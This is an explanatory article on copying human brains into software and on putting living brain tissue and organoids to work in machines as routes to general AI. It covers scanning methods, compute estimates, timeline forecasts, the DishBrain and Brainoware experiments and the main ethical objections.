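# Copying or transplanting brains to build artificial general intelligence, and the ethical objections

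## What is being proposed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do roughly all the intellectual work that humans can. Most attempts to build one train software on large amounts of text and other data. A much smaller group of researchers would start from the human brain instead, either by copying a brain into software or by keeping living brain tissue working inside a machine. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on copying brains into software.

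### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A neuron receives signals through branched projections called dendrites and sends its own signal along another projection, the axon. That signal is a spike (or action potential), a brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulse. The junction where one neuron signals to another is a synapse. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire (an excitatory connection) or less likely to fire (an inhibitory one). Synapses differ in strength, and repeated stimulation can strengthen them. Brains learn through plasticity, meaning changes in the strength of synapses and the growth and loss of connections.

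The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. It comes from a count of four men's brains published in 2009, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, showed that with so few brains, the data fit any average between about 73 and 99 billion. The only other count he found, of five elderly women's brains, gives between 61 and 73 billion, and nobody has explained the gap. So 86 billion is a convention, and only its order of magnitude is secure. Synapses are even harder to count. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated that a human brain has at least 100 trillion synaptic strengths, which is more than a thousand for each neuron.

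A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. Much of the dispute over copying brains is about how far such a map determines what a brain does.

### Three proposals

One proposal is to model a living person's brain from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which scans the head without surgery. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes one such model, the Digital Brain, built at Fudan University in Shanghai from scans of Jianfeng Feng, the paper's corresponding author. The team used nearly 24,000 voxels, the smallest blocks of tissue that a scan distinguishes. They gave each voxel an average of about 3.6 million model neurons, depending on its volume of grey matter. They derived the probability that neurons in one voxel connect to neurons in another from a form of MRI that tracks the diffusion of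 water through the brain's white matter.

Each unit in the model is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, loses charge over time and fires when it reaches a threshold. No scan of a living head shows the strength of a synapse, so the team fitted the strengths to functional MRI recordings, which track blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. An algorithm adjusted the strengths until the model's simulated blood-oxygen signal followed the recorded one. Neurons of the same type in the same voxel drew their strengths from one shared distribution, so the model contains statistics for each voxel of Feng's brain but none of his individual connections. The largest version had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, ran on 14,012 graphics processors and took between 65 and 119 seconds to simulate one second of brain time.

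With the subject at rest, the simulated and recorded signals had an average correlation of 0.93. This measures fit, since the team had tuned the model to those same recordings. In a more demanding test, one of the authors rated how pleasant he found a series of pictures. The team fitted only the region that receives visual input and let activity spread through the rest of the model. The average correlation across the brain fell to 0.53, and ratings predicted from the model's activity correlated with his actual ratings at 0.575. Lu and colleagues say scientists could use the Digital Brain to test hypotheses about subjects including AGI. They also acknowledge that it lacks the changes in synapses that accompany learning, which is a large omission in anything meant to lead to general intelligence.

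A different proposal requires the brain to die so that its synapses can be imaged. Sandberg and Bostrom describe the basic idea as scanning a particular brain's structure in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. In the procedure that Zanichelli and colleagues set out, researchers first record the activity of neurons in the living animal, because a wiring map does not reveal firing rates or the properties of synapses. After the animal dies, technicians fix the brain chemically, remove it, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image every section under an electron microscope. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. An alternative to electron microscopy, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until a light microscope can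 resolve the synapses, and preserves molecular labels that electron microscopy mostly misses. Finally, modellers give each neuron a set of equations, tune them to the recordings and connect the result to a simulated or robotic body. Researchers have complete maps at this resolution only for small animals such as the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly.

The remaining proposal is to keep a living brain, or a piece of living brain tissue, working instead of copying it, while a machine supplies its inputs, outputs and life support. Laboratories can already grow small clusters of brain tissue, known as brain organoids, from human stem cells and keep them on electronics. In *Brains and machines*, Palmer describes a technician at the Wyss Centre in Geneva taking a plate out of an incubator. Each well holds a tiny piece of human brain tissue on an array of electrodes, and a screen shows the neurons'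 spikes. These electrodes pick up signals from the tissue. To put the tissue to work, a machine would also have to send signals in and use the response.

People sometimes call this "brain-computer transplantation", but the phrase has no settled meaning. It could equally mean transferring a mind into software or surgically moving a brain into a new body. It also resembles "brain-computer interface", which Sheikh (2023), in *Restoring Body Functions with Brain-Computer Interfaces*, explains as a device that helps people by translating information from their neurons into commands for software or other devices. Here, transplantation means putting living tissue into a machine as one of its working parts, whereas a patient with a brain-computer interface is the machine's user.

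### Emulation and simulation

Whether a model counts as a copy at all depends on a distinction that Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed from computer science. A simulation reproduces what a system does. An emulation reproduces it by way of the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. They also give the distinction a mathematical form. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, I its inputs and O its outputs. The brain develops by some rule f and produces outputs by some rule g:

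x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

A model has its own state X and rules F and G. It simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as the brain's rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This definition is too strict for chaotic systems, in which tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original diverge, and as few as three connected neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does something the original might have done.

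Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the trace the memory left in the brain, or report that there is none. This is a thought experiment, but the reasoning is sound enough, because a diary contains far less information than is needed to determine the state of the writer's brain. Recording more of the person's life would not obviously help. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an estimate that a record of a whole lifetime's experience would come to less than 2 × 10^14 bits. That is at most about two bits for each synaptic strength, with nothing left over to specify which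 neurons the synapse joins.

In this usage, today's chatbots are simulations. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons praises large language models as "widely successful brain simulation models". He grants that they may reach human-level ability without being digital brains.

How much biology must a model contain before it qualifies as an emulation? On their website, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, list the conditions for a "minimal brain emulation":

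- The model covers approximately all the neurons.
- An accurate connectome, at the level of synapses, constrains it.
- It represents the diversity of cell types.
- Its neurons are at least point neurons, which ignore a cell's shape (the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one).
- It operates at the timescale of spiking.

The website uses the term "whole brain" only for models with at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The full report, dated September 2025, requires 90% of the neurons, which is the threshold used here. That is about 77 billion neurons in a brain of 86 billion.

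Under these conditions, the Digital Brain is a simulation regardless of how many neurons it has, because its connections come from probabilities between voxels and not from a synaptic connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that meeting the minimum conditions leaves open how accurate a model is. The website's list also omits plasticity, so a model could apparently qualify and still be unable to learn, which would disqualify it as AGI. Schons prefers a stricter standard, the "biologically faithful" emulation, which adds the growth and pruning of connections, neurons modelled in several compartments, interacting chemical signalling systems and a virtual body.

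What the copy must preserve also matters for AGI. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation with the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species from one that retains most of a particular individual's memories and skills. They add three further achievements, which they regard as poorly understood: an emulation that can fill a human social role, such as a job; one that has subjective experience; and one that is a continuation of the original person. AGI needs the general human range of abilities, or the capacity to do human jobs. It does not require the copy to be a particular person, and whether it requires subjective experience is disputed. Much of the ethical argument, however, depends on whether the copy has experiences and whether it is a particular person.

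### From *Mind Children* to the 2025 report

The idea of replacing the brain's parts with artificial ones goes back at least to the physicist J. D. Bernal in 1929, and science fiction took it up from the 1950s. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the first popular account in technical terms in *Mind Children* (1988), which describes software replacing a conscious brain neuron by neuron. A year later Ralph Merkle examined what it would take to analyse a whole brain with electron microscopes and image-processing software, and predicted that a complete analysis of the connections in a human brain was "only a few decades away". In 1994 the economist Robin Hanson considered what copyable minds would do to the economy.

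Sandberg and Bostrom brought this work together after a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. In their 2008 roadmap, they argued that extrapolations of existing technology might be enough to emulate a brain without fully understanding how it works. They thought emulation was unlikely to begin with Moravec's gradual replacement, because the replacing system would have to scan a living, changing brain while connecting to it seamlessly, and anyone with technology that good could instead take a brain apart and scan the pieces.

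Large projects were under way by then. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and the European Union's Human Brain Project, with a budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade, took up related goals in 2013. Schons grants that several of Blue Brain's original aims proved harder to reach than expected, but credits it with useful tools and data. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, the report he and his colleagues published in 2025 is the first assessment on this scale in almost 20 years. The institute, where one of the report's authors works, expects the emulation of a human brain in "likely a few decades", which is about what Merkle expected in 1989.

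### The positions and what divides them

The participants in the Oxford workshop deliberately avoided ethics and the philosophy of mind, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave out ethics, consciousness and the preservation of personality, so other people have had to raise those subjects. Advocates of copying see the brain as a working example of general intelligence that engineers could reproduce before they understand it. Advocates of living tissue would use its abilities directly.

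Some critics object on behalf of the minds that might result and the people whose brains are examined. If a copy can suffer, it has moral status, meaning that its interests count for its own sake. Linssen and Koene (2025), who work in the field, think it plausible that someone will build an emulation, and note in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that it would raise questions of moral status and personal agency.

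Other critics worry about harm to everyone else. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* attributes the harm to the research rather than the finished emulation, which it treats as an AGI roughly in line with human aims but still carrying large risks. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines whether emulations could instead make the arrival of AGI safer. Another objection, the argument from revulsion, holds that widespread disgust at a practice is evidence that the practice is wrong.

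These positions differ on four questions, some of which experiments could address. The first is what a scan can capture, which matters for both forms of copying but not for the use of living tissue. The second is whether a copied wiring diagram behaves like the brain it came from. If it does not, even a perfect connectome would be a poor start towards AGI. The third is whether the result would feel anything. The objection on behalf of the minds created requires at least a serious chance that it would, but the fear for everyone else does not. The fourth is whether public revulsion would stop the work, which is a separate matter from whether that revulsion is evidence of wrongdoing.

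## The case for copying a human brain

Human brains are physical objects with general intelligence, so general intelligence is physically possible. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that researchers can emulate a brain without a theory of how its parts produce intelligence. They need a database of the brain's parts and connections, and knowledge of the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment.

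Advocates argue that copying a piece of brain requires knowing how it is organised and how it responds to signals, but not why it is organised that way. Sandberg and Bostrom think scientists could know all the details and still not see how they produce intelligence. They give the example of rhythmic activity. If the brain binds concepts together through coherent oscillations, and these arise from the properties of neurons and their networks, then a model that gets the neurons and networks right will oscillate too, even if its builders know nothing about the role of oscillations. Advocates expect intelligence to arise in the same way.

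Copying a brain still requires some theory. Modellers have to know which data are relevant and understand behaviour well enough to tell whether the model is working. Copying therefore replaces one very hard question, what intelligence is, with many narrower ones about how each kind of part works. Whether this helps depends on how many kinds of part matter.

### The premises

A working brain is evidence of what software could do only if computers can reproduce the brain's abilities. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore assume computability, meaning that a computer can compute everything in the brain that affects behaviour. They rely on the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute whatever physical systems can compute. Nobody has proved the thesis, but to refute the assumption a critic would need to find an uncomputable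 process in the brain that affects behaviour, and there is no accepted example of one. The assumption looks fairly safe, although it does not settle how much computing power a copy would need.

The plan also requires what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that the particulars stop mattering below some level of detail. Computers have this property, so an emulator of an old games console can reproduce the logic of its chips and ignore the electric currents inside them. Turbulent fluids lack it because small eddies keep changing the large ones, so a model that leaves out the small eddies also gets the large ones wrong. Emulating a brain is infeasible if brains lack scale separation too.

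The weakest premise concerns how much detail a copy must include. The level of detail determines what a scan has to record and how much computing the copy needs, so uncertainty about it makes the rest of the case uncertain. At the 2007 workshop in Oxford, most participants guessed that the right level lay somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the chemistry inside each cell. Two thought it might be necessary, at least at first, to model the states or positions of protein complexes. Zanichelli and colleagues call the question central and unresolved, and list gap junctions (direct electrical connections between cells), particular proteins and non-neuronal cells among the features whose importance is unknown.

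For AGI, the greatest doubt is about learning. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the rules by which neurons respond to signals over milliseconds from the rules by which synapses change over hours and days. The fast rules seem robust, since people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The slow rules seem sensitive to molecular detail, since benzodiazepines, a class of sedative, impair the formation of memories, and sleep deprivation disrupts their consolidation. This is good evidence that a copy with slightly wrong learning rules would gradually become less like the person it came from. It is weaker evidence that the copy would lack general intelligence, because people who take sedatives or sleep badly still have it. But nobody knows how wrong the rules can be before a copy stops learning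 usefully.

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed emulating small neural systems at several levels of detail to see which levels reproduce what the real system does. They suggested the retina as a promising subject, and in 2008 they already saw no obstacle to trying to emulate a whole invertebrate. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend much the same strategy for worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies.

### How much computing a copy needs

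The computing power needed to simulate a human brain varies enormously with the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the operations per second required at each level. They projected when a million dollars would buy that much computing, using one trend for supercomputers and a slower one for ordinary machines.

| What the model represents | Operations per second | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend |
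|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical state of each part of each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Chemical concentrations in each part | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| Proteins and gene expression | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

These are order-of-magnitude figures, and at least one, the estimate for spiking neurons, looks too low. Its inputs are 10^15 connections, 10 operations each and 1,000 steps a second, which multiply to 10^19 operations a second. The supercomputer trend was also too optimistic. The memo gives a price of $2 an hour for renting an H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. At that rate, a million dollars buys 10^18 operations a second for about 33 hours.

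The memo bases its own estimate on data that Zanichelli and colleagues published. Each of 86 billion neurons has five compartments, or sections with their own voltage, and obeys the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe how ions cross the cell's membrane. Each of 170 trillion synapses follows the Tsodyks-Markram model, in which a synapse has a store of resources that it uses up when active and recovers at rest. The simulation advances 10,000 steps a second. A neuron then costs about 3.45 × 10^6 operations a second and a synapse about 8 × 10^4, so the total is

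(8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 × 10^6) + (1.7 × 10^14 × 8 × 10^4) ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second.

An H100 performs about 67 × 10^12 operations a second on this sort of arithmetic, which gives roughly 209,000 chips.

The estimated computation per neuron is plausible. It works out at 690 operations per compartment per millisecond, and Zanichelli and colleagues put a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron at anywhere from a few hundred to well over a thousand. The number of synapses matters much more, since synapses account for 98% of the total. With the 10^15 synapses that Sandberg and Bostrom assumed, the total would be about six times higher.

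However, the estimate of 209,000 chips covers only the arithmetic. The chips also have to fetch the state of every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second. For 170 trillion synapses at 16 bytes each, that means moving about 27 × 10^18 bytes a second, which would require some nine million chips if no data were reused. The memo assumes that reusing data would reduce this number, but its estimate is still 400,000 to a million.

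Nearly all of that traffic is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire between one and five times a second on average, so a given synapse receives nothing in almost every step. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, calculating in one go how far the synapse's state has decayed since the last update. Each update takes about 100 operations, so at one spike a second a synapse needs about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000. The neurons still need updating at every step, and their 3 × 10^17 operations a second now make up most of the total. After allowing for irregular memory access and communication between chips, the memo estimates an overall saving of 10 to 50 times.

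This appears to contradict Sandberg and Bostrom's conclusion that event-driven simulation is no faster for densely connected networks, but the two calculations are compatible. Theirs depends on how often the neurons need updating. A neuron with 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second, gets an input every 0.1 milliseconds on average, which leaves no quiet interval to skip. The memo's saving comes from the synapses.

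With the arithmetic reduced this far, memory determines the number of chips, since the computer must store every synapse whether or not it is active. The memo adds long-term plasticity, which the original estimate left out, doubling storage to 32 bytes per synapse, or about 5 petabytes (5 × 10^15 bytes) in all. Storing some of the numbers less precisely reduces that to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs about 40,000 of them. The memo's lower figures of 20,000 and 10,000 assume that modellers can also delete many of the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has validated for a detailed brain model. If the plasticity variables need full precision, storage rises to 4.5 petabytes, which requires about 56,000 chips. So 40,000 is the figure to use, though it could be too low.

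The memo's author worked out these numbers with Claude, a language model, and describes them as rough. Zanichelli and colleagues support the main finding. They also name memory and the connections between chips, rather than processing power, as the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains. There is no practical demonstration. The closest is Fudan University's Digital Brain, which ran about a hundred times slower than a living brain even though it used much simpler neurons and, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, five to ten times too few synapses per neuron.

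Even so, a shortage of chips no longer looks like the main obstacle. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. That would be enough to run 2,000 emulations at 20,000 chips each, although no one yet has a copy of a brain to load.

### Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project and what has changed

Sceptics can point to two expensive projects. The Blue Brain Project began by simulating a single cortical column, a small cylinder of tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom describe the simulation as having about 10,000 neurons with realistic shapes and 10^8 synapses, running on 8,000 processors. Henry Markram, who led the project, said in 2009 that a model of a human brain was possible within ten years. In 2015 he and his colleagues published a reconstruction of about 31,000 neurons from the cortex of a young rat. The Human Brain Project, which he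 also helped to found, ended in 2023. Its most lasting product is probably EBRAINS, a shared platform for data and software. Zanichelli and colleagues include it among the repositories that hold most of the field's well-organised data.

Neither project produced a working copy of a whole mammalian brain. Schons says in the Asimov Press essay that existing models of the mouse brain still cover only regions of it, such as 50,000 neurons from a column of the visual cortex.

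This counts heavily against the forecasts that came with the projects, but less against the argument for copying, because the large simulations of that period were not copies of any actual brain. Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that such models were not based on scans, and that modellers drew the properties of individual neurons from preset random distributions. The failure of a model like that cannot show that a faithful copy would also fail.

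Advocates say the data are starting to become available. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recordings of neural activity carry about a hundred times as much information as they did in 2008, counting both the number of neurons and how often instruments sample them. Microscopists can image about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex at once. Mapping has also become much cheaper, which is largely why Schons changed his mind about emulation. In 2023 he thought it absurd, after reading an estimate that mapping one mouse brain could take 17 years. He now believes about five years and $100 million would be enough.

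Most of the progress, however, has been in mapping how brains are wired, while the weakest premise in the case for copying a brain concerns what else a model has to include. No method can yet record every spike from at least 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. Data on wiring and activity from the same individual are extremely rare, and most models still omit neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond.

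### When a human emulation might arrive

Schons expects a human brain to run on a computer "likely in the next few decades", within the lifetime of his readers. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) gives the best-known dated estimate, a 50% chance by 2064. The 2008 roadmap, which Sandberg co-wrote, gave a looser forecast that human emulations should be possible before mid-century if models of the neurons' electrical behaviour are detailed enough.

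A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times over and counts the results. Sandberg generated 100,000 futures. In each he drew a required level of detail, centred on the electrical behaviour of neurons, and a computing budget of between a million and a billion dollars. He also drew a curve for the future price of computing. Serious work on scanning begins at some point within 30 years and takes about a decade, give or take another. The neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a running model starts at the same time and has a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years. Emulation arrives when the slowest of the three is ready:

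T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience).

Of the futures in which copying a brain succeeds, only 2.4% reach that point before 2040, a quarter before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. An earlier version of the paper, which used different data on the price of computing, gave a median of 2059.

The paper's 2064 figure applies only if emulation ever arrives. In 20% of the model's futures, computing never becomes cheap enough, and including those reduces the chance of an emulation by 2064 to about 40%. The model also assumes that the neuroscience problems can be solved. *Computing cost floor soon*, a blog post about the earlier version, criticises the assumption that the cost of computing will soon reach a floor. Sandberg calls that assumption pessimistic, but says that other ways of fitting the curve do not drastically change his conclusions.

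A bigger problem is that hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of Sandberg's simulated futures, and the AI industry has since bought chips on a scale that may well remove that constraint. The date would then depend more on neuroscience, which Sandberg says is the hardest part to estimate. He describes the model's output as largely a combination of his own guesses, so the 2064 date is best read as one expert's careful opinion in 2014.

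### The reply from machine learning

The main objection to copying as a route to AGI is that training software will get there first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) collected the forecasts available early that year. Some leaders of AI laboratories expected AGI within one to four years. Prediction markets, and models that extrapolate from computing power, put it in the 2030s. The latest dates came from a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. They put the full automation of labour at 2116, but that includes the time employers would take to adopt the machines.

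Compared with these dates, emulation looks late. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, Sandberg's model gives emulation almost no chance of arriving first. Even by 2047, fewer than a quarter of the model's successful futures have produced an emulation. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasts are not very reliable either, because the field has no resolved predictions with which to calibrate its methods. But the errors would have to be large, and in the right direction, for emulation to arrive before AGI.

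In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that emulation had an advantage over AI because its goal was well defined, whereas nobody could measure how far AI was from success. The positions have since reversed. AI now has many tests of ability, though imperfect ones, and far more money, while emulation lacks agreed standards for judging progress. Schons took up the subject hoping to make advanced AI safer by giving it human patterns of thought, but he says the speed of AI development has left him less certain of that.

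Emulation would also be expensive. At the memo's central estimate of 20,000 chips, one emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour and run at no more than about five times human speed. An hour of its thinking would therefore cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Cheaper emulations may be possible. The memo cites a 2020 estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that 10^15 operations a second, the capacity of about 15 H100s, could match what the brain accomplishes. However, a program that matched the brain's abilities by some other method would be a simulation in the sense used here, and nobody has shown that an emulation can run on so little computing power.

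The memo's author thinks emulation would still take about a year or more, even with help from superintelligent AI. Software could take over tracing neurons and designing experiments, but much of the work is physical. Neurons grown for experiments on learning need one to three months to mature, and tissue needs weeks of chemical preparation. Researchers would also want to test the whole procedure on at least one mouse before destroying a human brain, because they could not go back for anything the scan missed. The most optimistic schedule is about six months, which assumes some $10 billion of equipment and that everything works the first time. The estimate also assumes that AI can solve the learning rules once it has the data. If the estimate is right, the decades in the human forecasts mostly reflect a shortage of researchers and money, and emulation would be something AGI makes possible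 rather than a way to reach it.

Copying would become important again if machine learning stalled. One reason to study the brain then would be to find what the machines lacked, which would not necessarily require emulation. Neuroscience has only a modest record of helping AI in this way. By the memo's count, it contributed directly to the original idea of the neural network and to the convolutional networks used for images, but nothing meaningful to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The memo suggests a 20% chance per decade of a neuroscience discovery that would advance AI by five years, and calls this estimate generous. If machine learning had stalled, there would also be no superintelligent help with the neuroscience, so Sandberg's 2064 would be a better guide to when emulation would arrive than the memo's single year.

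## The case for putting living brain tissue to work in machines

Copying a brain requires a scan, a decision about how much detail to keep, and a set of learning rules that nobody yet has. Living tissue avoids these problems because its neurons already learn by the right rules, whether or not anyone understands them. *Organoid intelligence (OI)* (Smirnova, Hartung and colleagues, 2023) named this approach and set out a research plan to surround brain organoids with electrodes, connect them to sensors and to one another, and train them to compute.

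Proponents mainly hope for more efficient computers and a better understanding of diseases such as dementia. But *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a general intelligence made of living neurons could in theory arrive before AGI, because biological systems are so efficient.

### The argument from efficiency

Frontier, the most powerful supercomputer in 2022, performs about 10^18 operations a second and draws 21 megawatts. Smirnova and colleagues estimate that the human brain works at a similar rate on about 20 watts, roughly a millionth of the power. A zebrafish larva needs a tenth of a microwatt to hunt prey and avoid predators.

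Brains also learn from fewer examples than machines do. People need about ten examples to learn to judge whether two things are the same or different, and honeybees need about a hundred. In 2018, machines still failed at this after ten million. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at the board game Go, trained on 160,000 games. Someone playing five hours a day would take more than 175 years to play that many.

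But these figures describe whole animals. A person who learns "same" and "different" from ten examples has a brain organised by evolution and years of visual experience. Neurons in a dish lack both that organisation and that experience. The figures for machines are also dated. Language models can now learn many new tasks from a few examples, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

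The power comparison has a similar weakness. Smirnova and colleagues acknowledge that an organoid computer's energy use would be very different from a brain's, because cell culture equipment uses so much energy relative to the tissue it supports. At the brain's rate, 800,000 neurons would need about 0.2 milliwatts, but their incubator, pumps and electronics use thousands of times more. An organoid computer would save energy only if the same equipment could support vastly more cells.

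### How a machine communicates with neurons

Researchers usually start with skin or blood cells from a volunteer. They reprogram these into stem cells, turn the stem cells into neurons and grow the neurons on a multielectrode array, a chip covered with tiny electrodes that can stimulate cells and record from them. The best-known commercial version is the CL1, which the Australian company Cortical Labs introduced in 2025. It has about 800,000 human neurons and 64 electrodes, 60 of which users can control, according to *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues, 2026).

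Software translates the state of a task into electrical pulses. In a video game, for example, the choice of electrode and the rate of the pulses can represent the position of a ball. The pulses make some neurons fire, and activity spreads through the network. Other electrodes detect the spikes, which the software counts and converts into an action, such as moving a paddle up if one region fires more than another. The software then updates the game, sends the neurons a signal that depends on how well they did, and repeats the cycle.

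Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, express this cycle mathematically. If x is the input at some moment and y the resulting action, then

y = d(b(e(x))),

where e encodes the input as pulses, b is the neurons' response and d decodes their spikes. Feedback is supposed to improve b. When programmers train an artificial network, an algorithm calculates how to change each connection and changes it. Nobody can do that to the synapses in a dish. Engineers can only choose e, d and the feedback, and the cells do the rest.

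Neurons that have no body and want nothing have no obvious reward. Kagan and colleagues based their choice of reward on the free energy principle, a theory developed by their co-author, the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to the theory, living systems adjust themselves and act on their surroundings to reduce the mismatch between the signals they expect and the signals they get. Predictable stimulation should therefore work as a reward, and random stimulation as a punishment.

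### DishBrain

Kagan and colleagues tested this with DishBrain, a system in which cultures of human or mouse neurons played a simplified version of the arcade game Pong. *Playing Brains*, a later discussion of the ethics, gives the number of cells as about a million per array, while press accounts usually give 800,000. Eight electrodes signalled where the ball was, and activity in two other areas moved the paddle up or down. If the paddle hit the ball, every electrode delivered the same regular pulses for a tenth of a second. If it missed, the neurons received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction.

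The main experiment consisted of 399 sessions and compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen. The controls were chips with nutrient fluid but no cells, cultures that moved the paddle without receiving information about the ball, and a simulated paddle driven by random noise. Only the cultures that played with full information improved, and in the later period both the human and the mouse cells had longer rallies than every control group. The human cells started out worse than the chips without cells, so part of their improvement only made up for that deficit.

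The reported t statistics imply that the average improvement was about 0.9 times its standard deviation across sessions for human cells (t = 10.44, 138 sessions) and 0.6 times for mouse cells (t = 6.15, 101 sessions), which are medium to large effects by the usual conventions. However, the sessions came from only 11 human and 9 mouse cultures, and the published p-value for human cells, 4 × 10^-19, matches a test that treats every session as independent. The p-value therefore overstates the strength of the evidence. The cultures also played poorly. The researchers counted anything over three consecutive hits as a long rally, and performance did not improve from one day to the next.

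A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. After a miss, some cultures received the usual random stimulation, some received silence, and for others the ball bounced and play continued. Only the first group improved over the session, which is good evidence that feedback mattered. The experiment is weaker evidence for the theory behind the feedback, because the researchers' proxy for surprise, disorder in the neurons' firing, rose even more after silence than after random stimulation, yet silence did not produce learning over time.

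The word "sentience" in the title caused more argument than the results. Kagan and colleagues define it as "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. DishBrain arguably meets that definition, but so might a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. Most people take sentience to mean the capacity to feel, which a game of Pong does not test. In 2023 Fuat Balcı and other neuroscientists objected in the same journal to the claims of intelligence and sentience. Smirnova and colleagues, who include Kagan, write that such terms "cannot be directly translated to simple cell culture models". The experiment is best described as evidence of short-term learning.

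### Does the tissue learn, or the software?

Brainoware, which Cai and colleagues introduced in 2023, used a brain organoid instead of a flat layer of cells. It relied on reservoir computing. As *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* explains, electrical signals go into the organoid, and a program learns to interpret the activity that comes out. The organoid acts as the reservoir, a complicated system whose response makes different inputs easier to tell apart. Cai and colleagues used it to recognise speakers from recordings of vowels and to predict the behaviour of a nonlinear equation. Speaker-recognition accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% with training, and the improvement disappeared when they gave the organoid a drug that blocks plasticity, which suggests that some of the learning took place in the tissue.

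A reservoir does not have to learn or even be alive. In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka used ripples in a bucket of water to distinguish the spoken words "zero" and "one". A result from reservoir computing is therefore poor evidence that the tissue is intelligent unless researchers show that the tissue itself changed.

The same caution applies to a recent Braille experiment, in which all the learning took place in the software, not in the brain organoids. FinalSpark, a Swiss company, gives researchers remote access to 16 human brain organoids at any hour, according to *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing*. In *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, researchers converted the feel of Braille letters into electrical pulses and used the organoids' responses to identify the letters. McRae (2026), in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide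 robot dogs*, reports an accuracy of 61% with one organoid and 83% with three combined.

Ash Robbins and his colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, tried to teach organoids made of mouse cells. Jacobs, in *Lab-grown brain tissue successfully solves a classic AI training problem*, describes how the organoids controlled a simulated cart with a pole hinged on top, which falls unless the cart keeps making small corrections. When a series of attempts went worse than average, an algorithm chose particular neurons to stimulate. Organoids that received this targeted stimulation reached proficient control in 46% of test cycles, more than ten times the rate of those that received random stimulation or none. The improvement was gone after about 45 minutes without activity.

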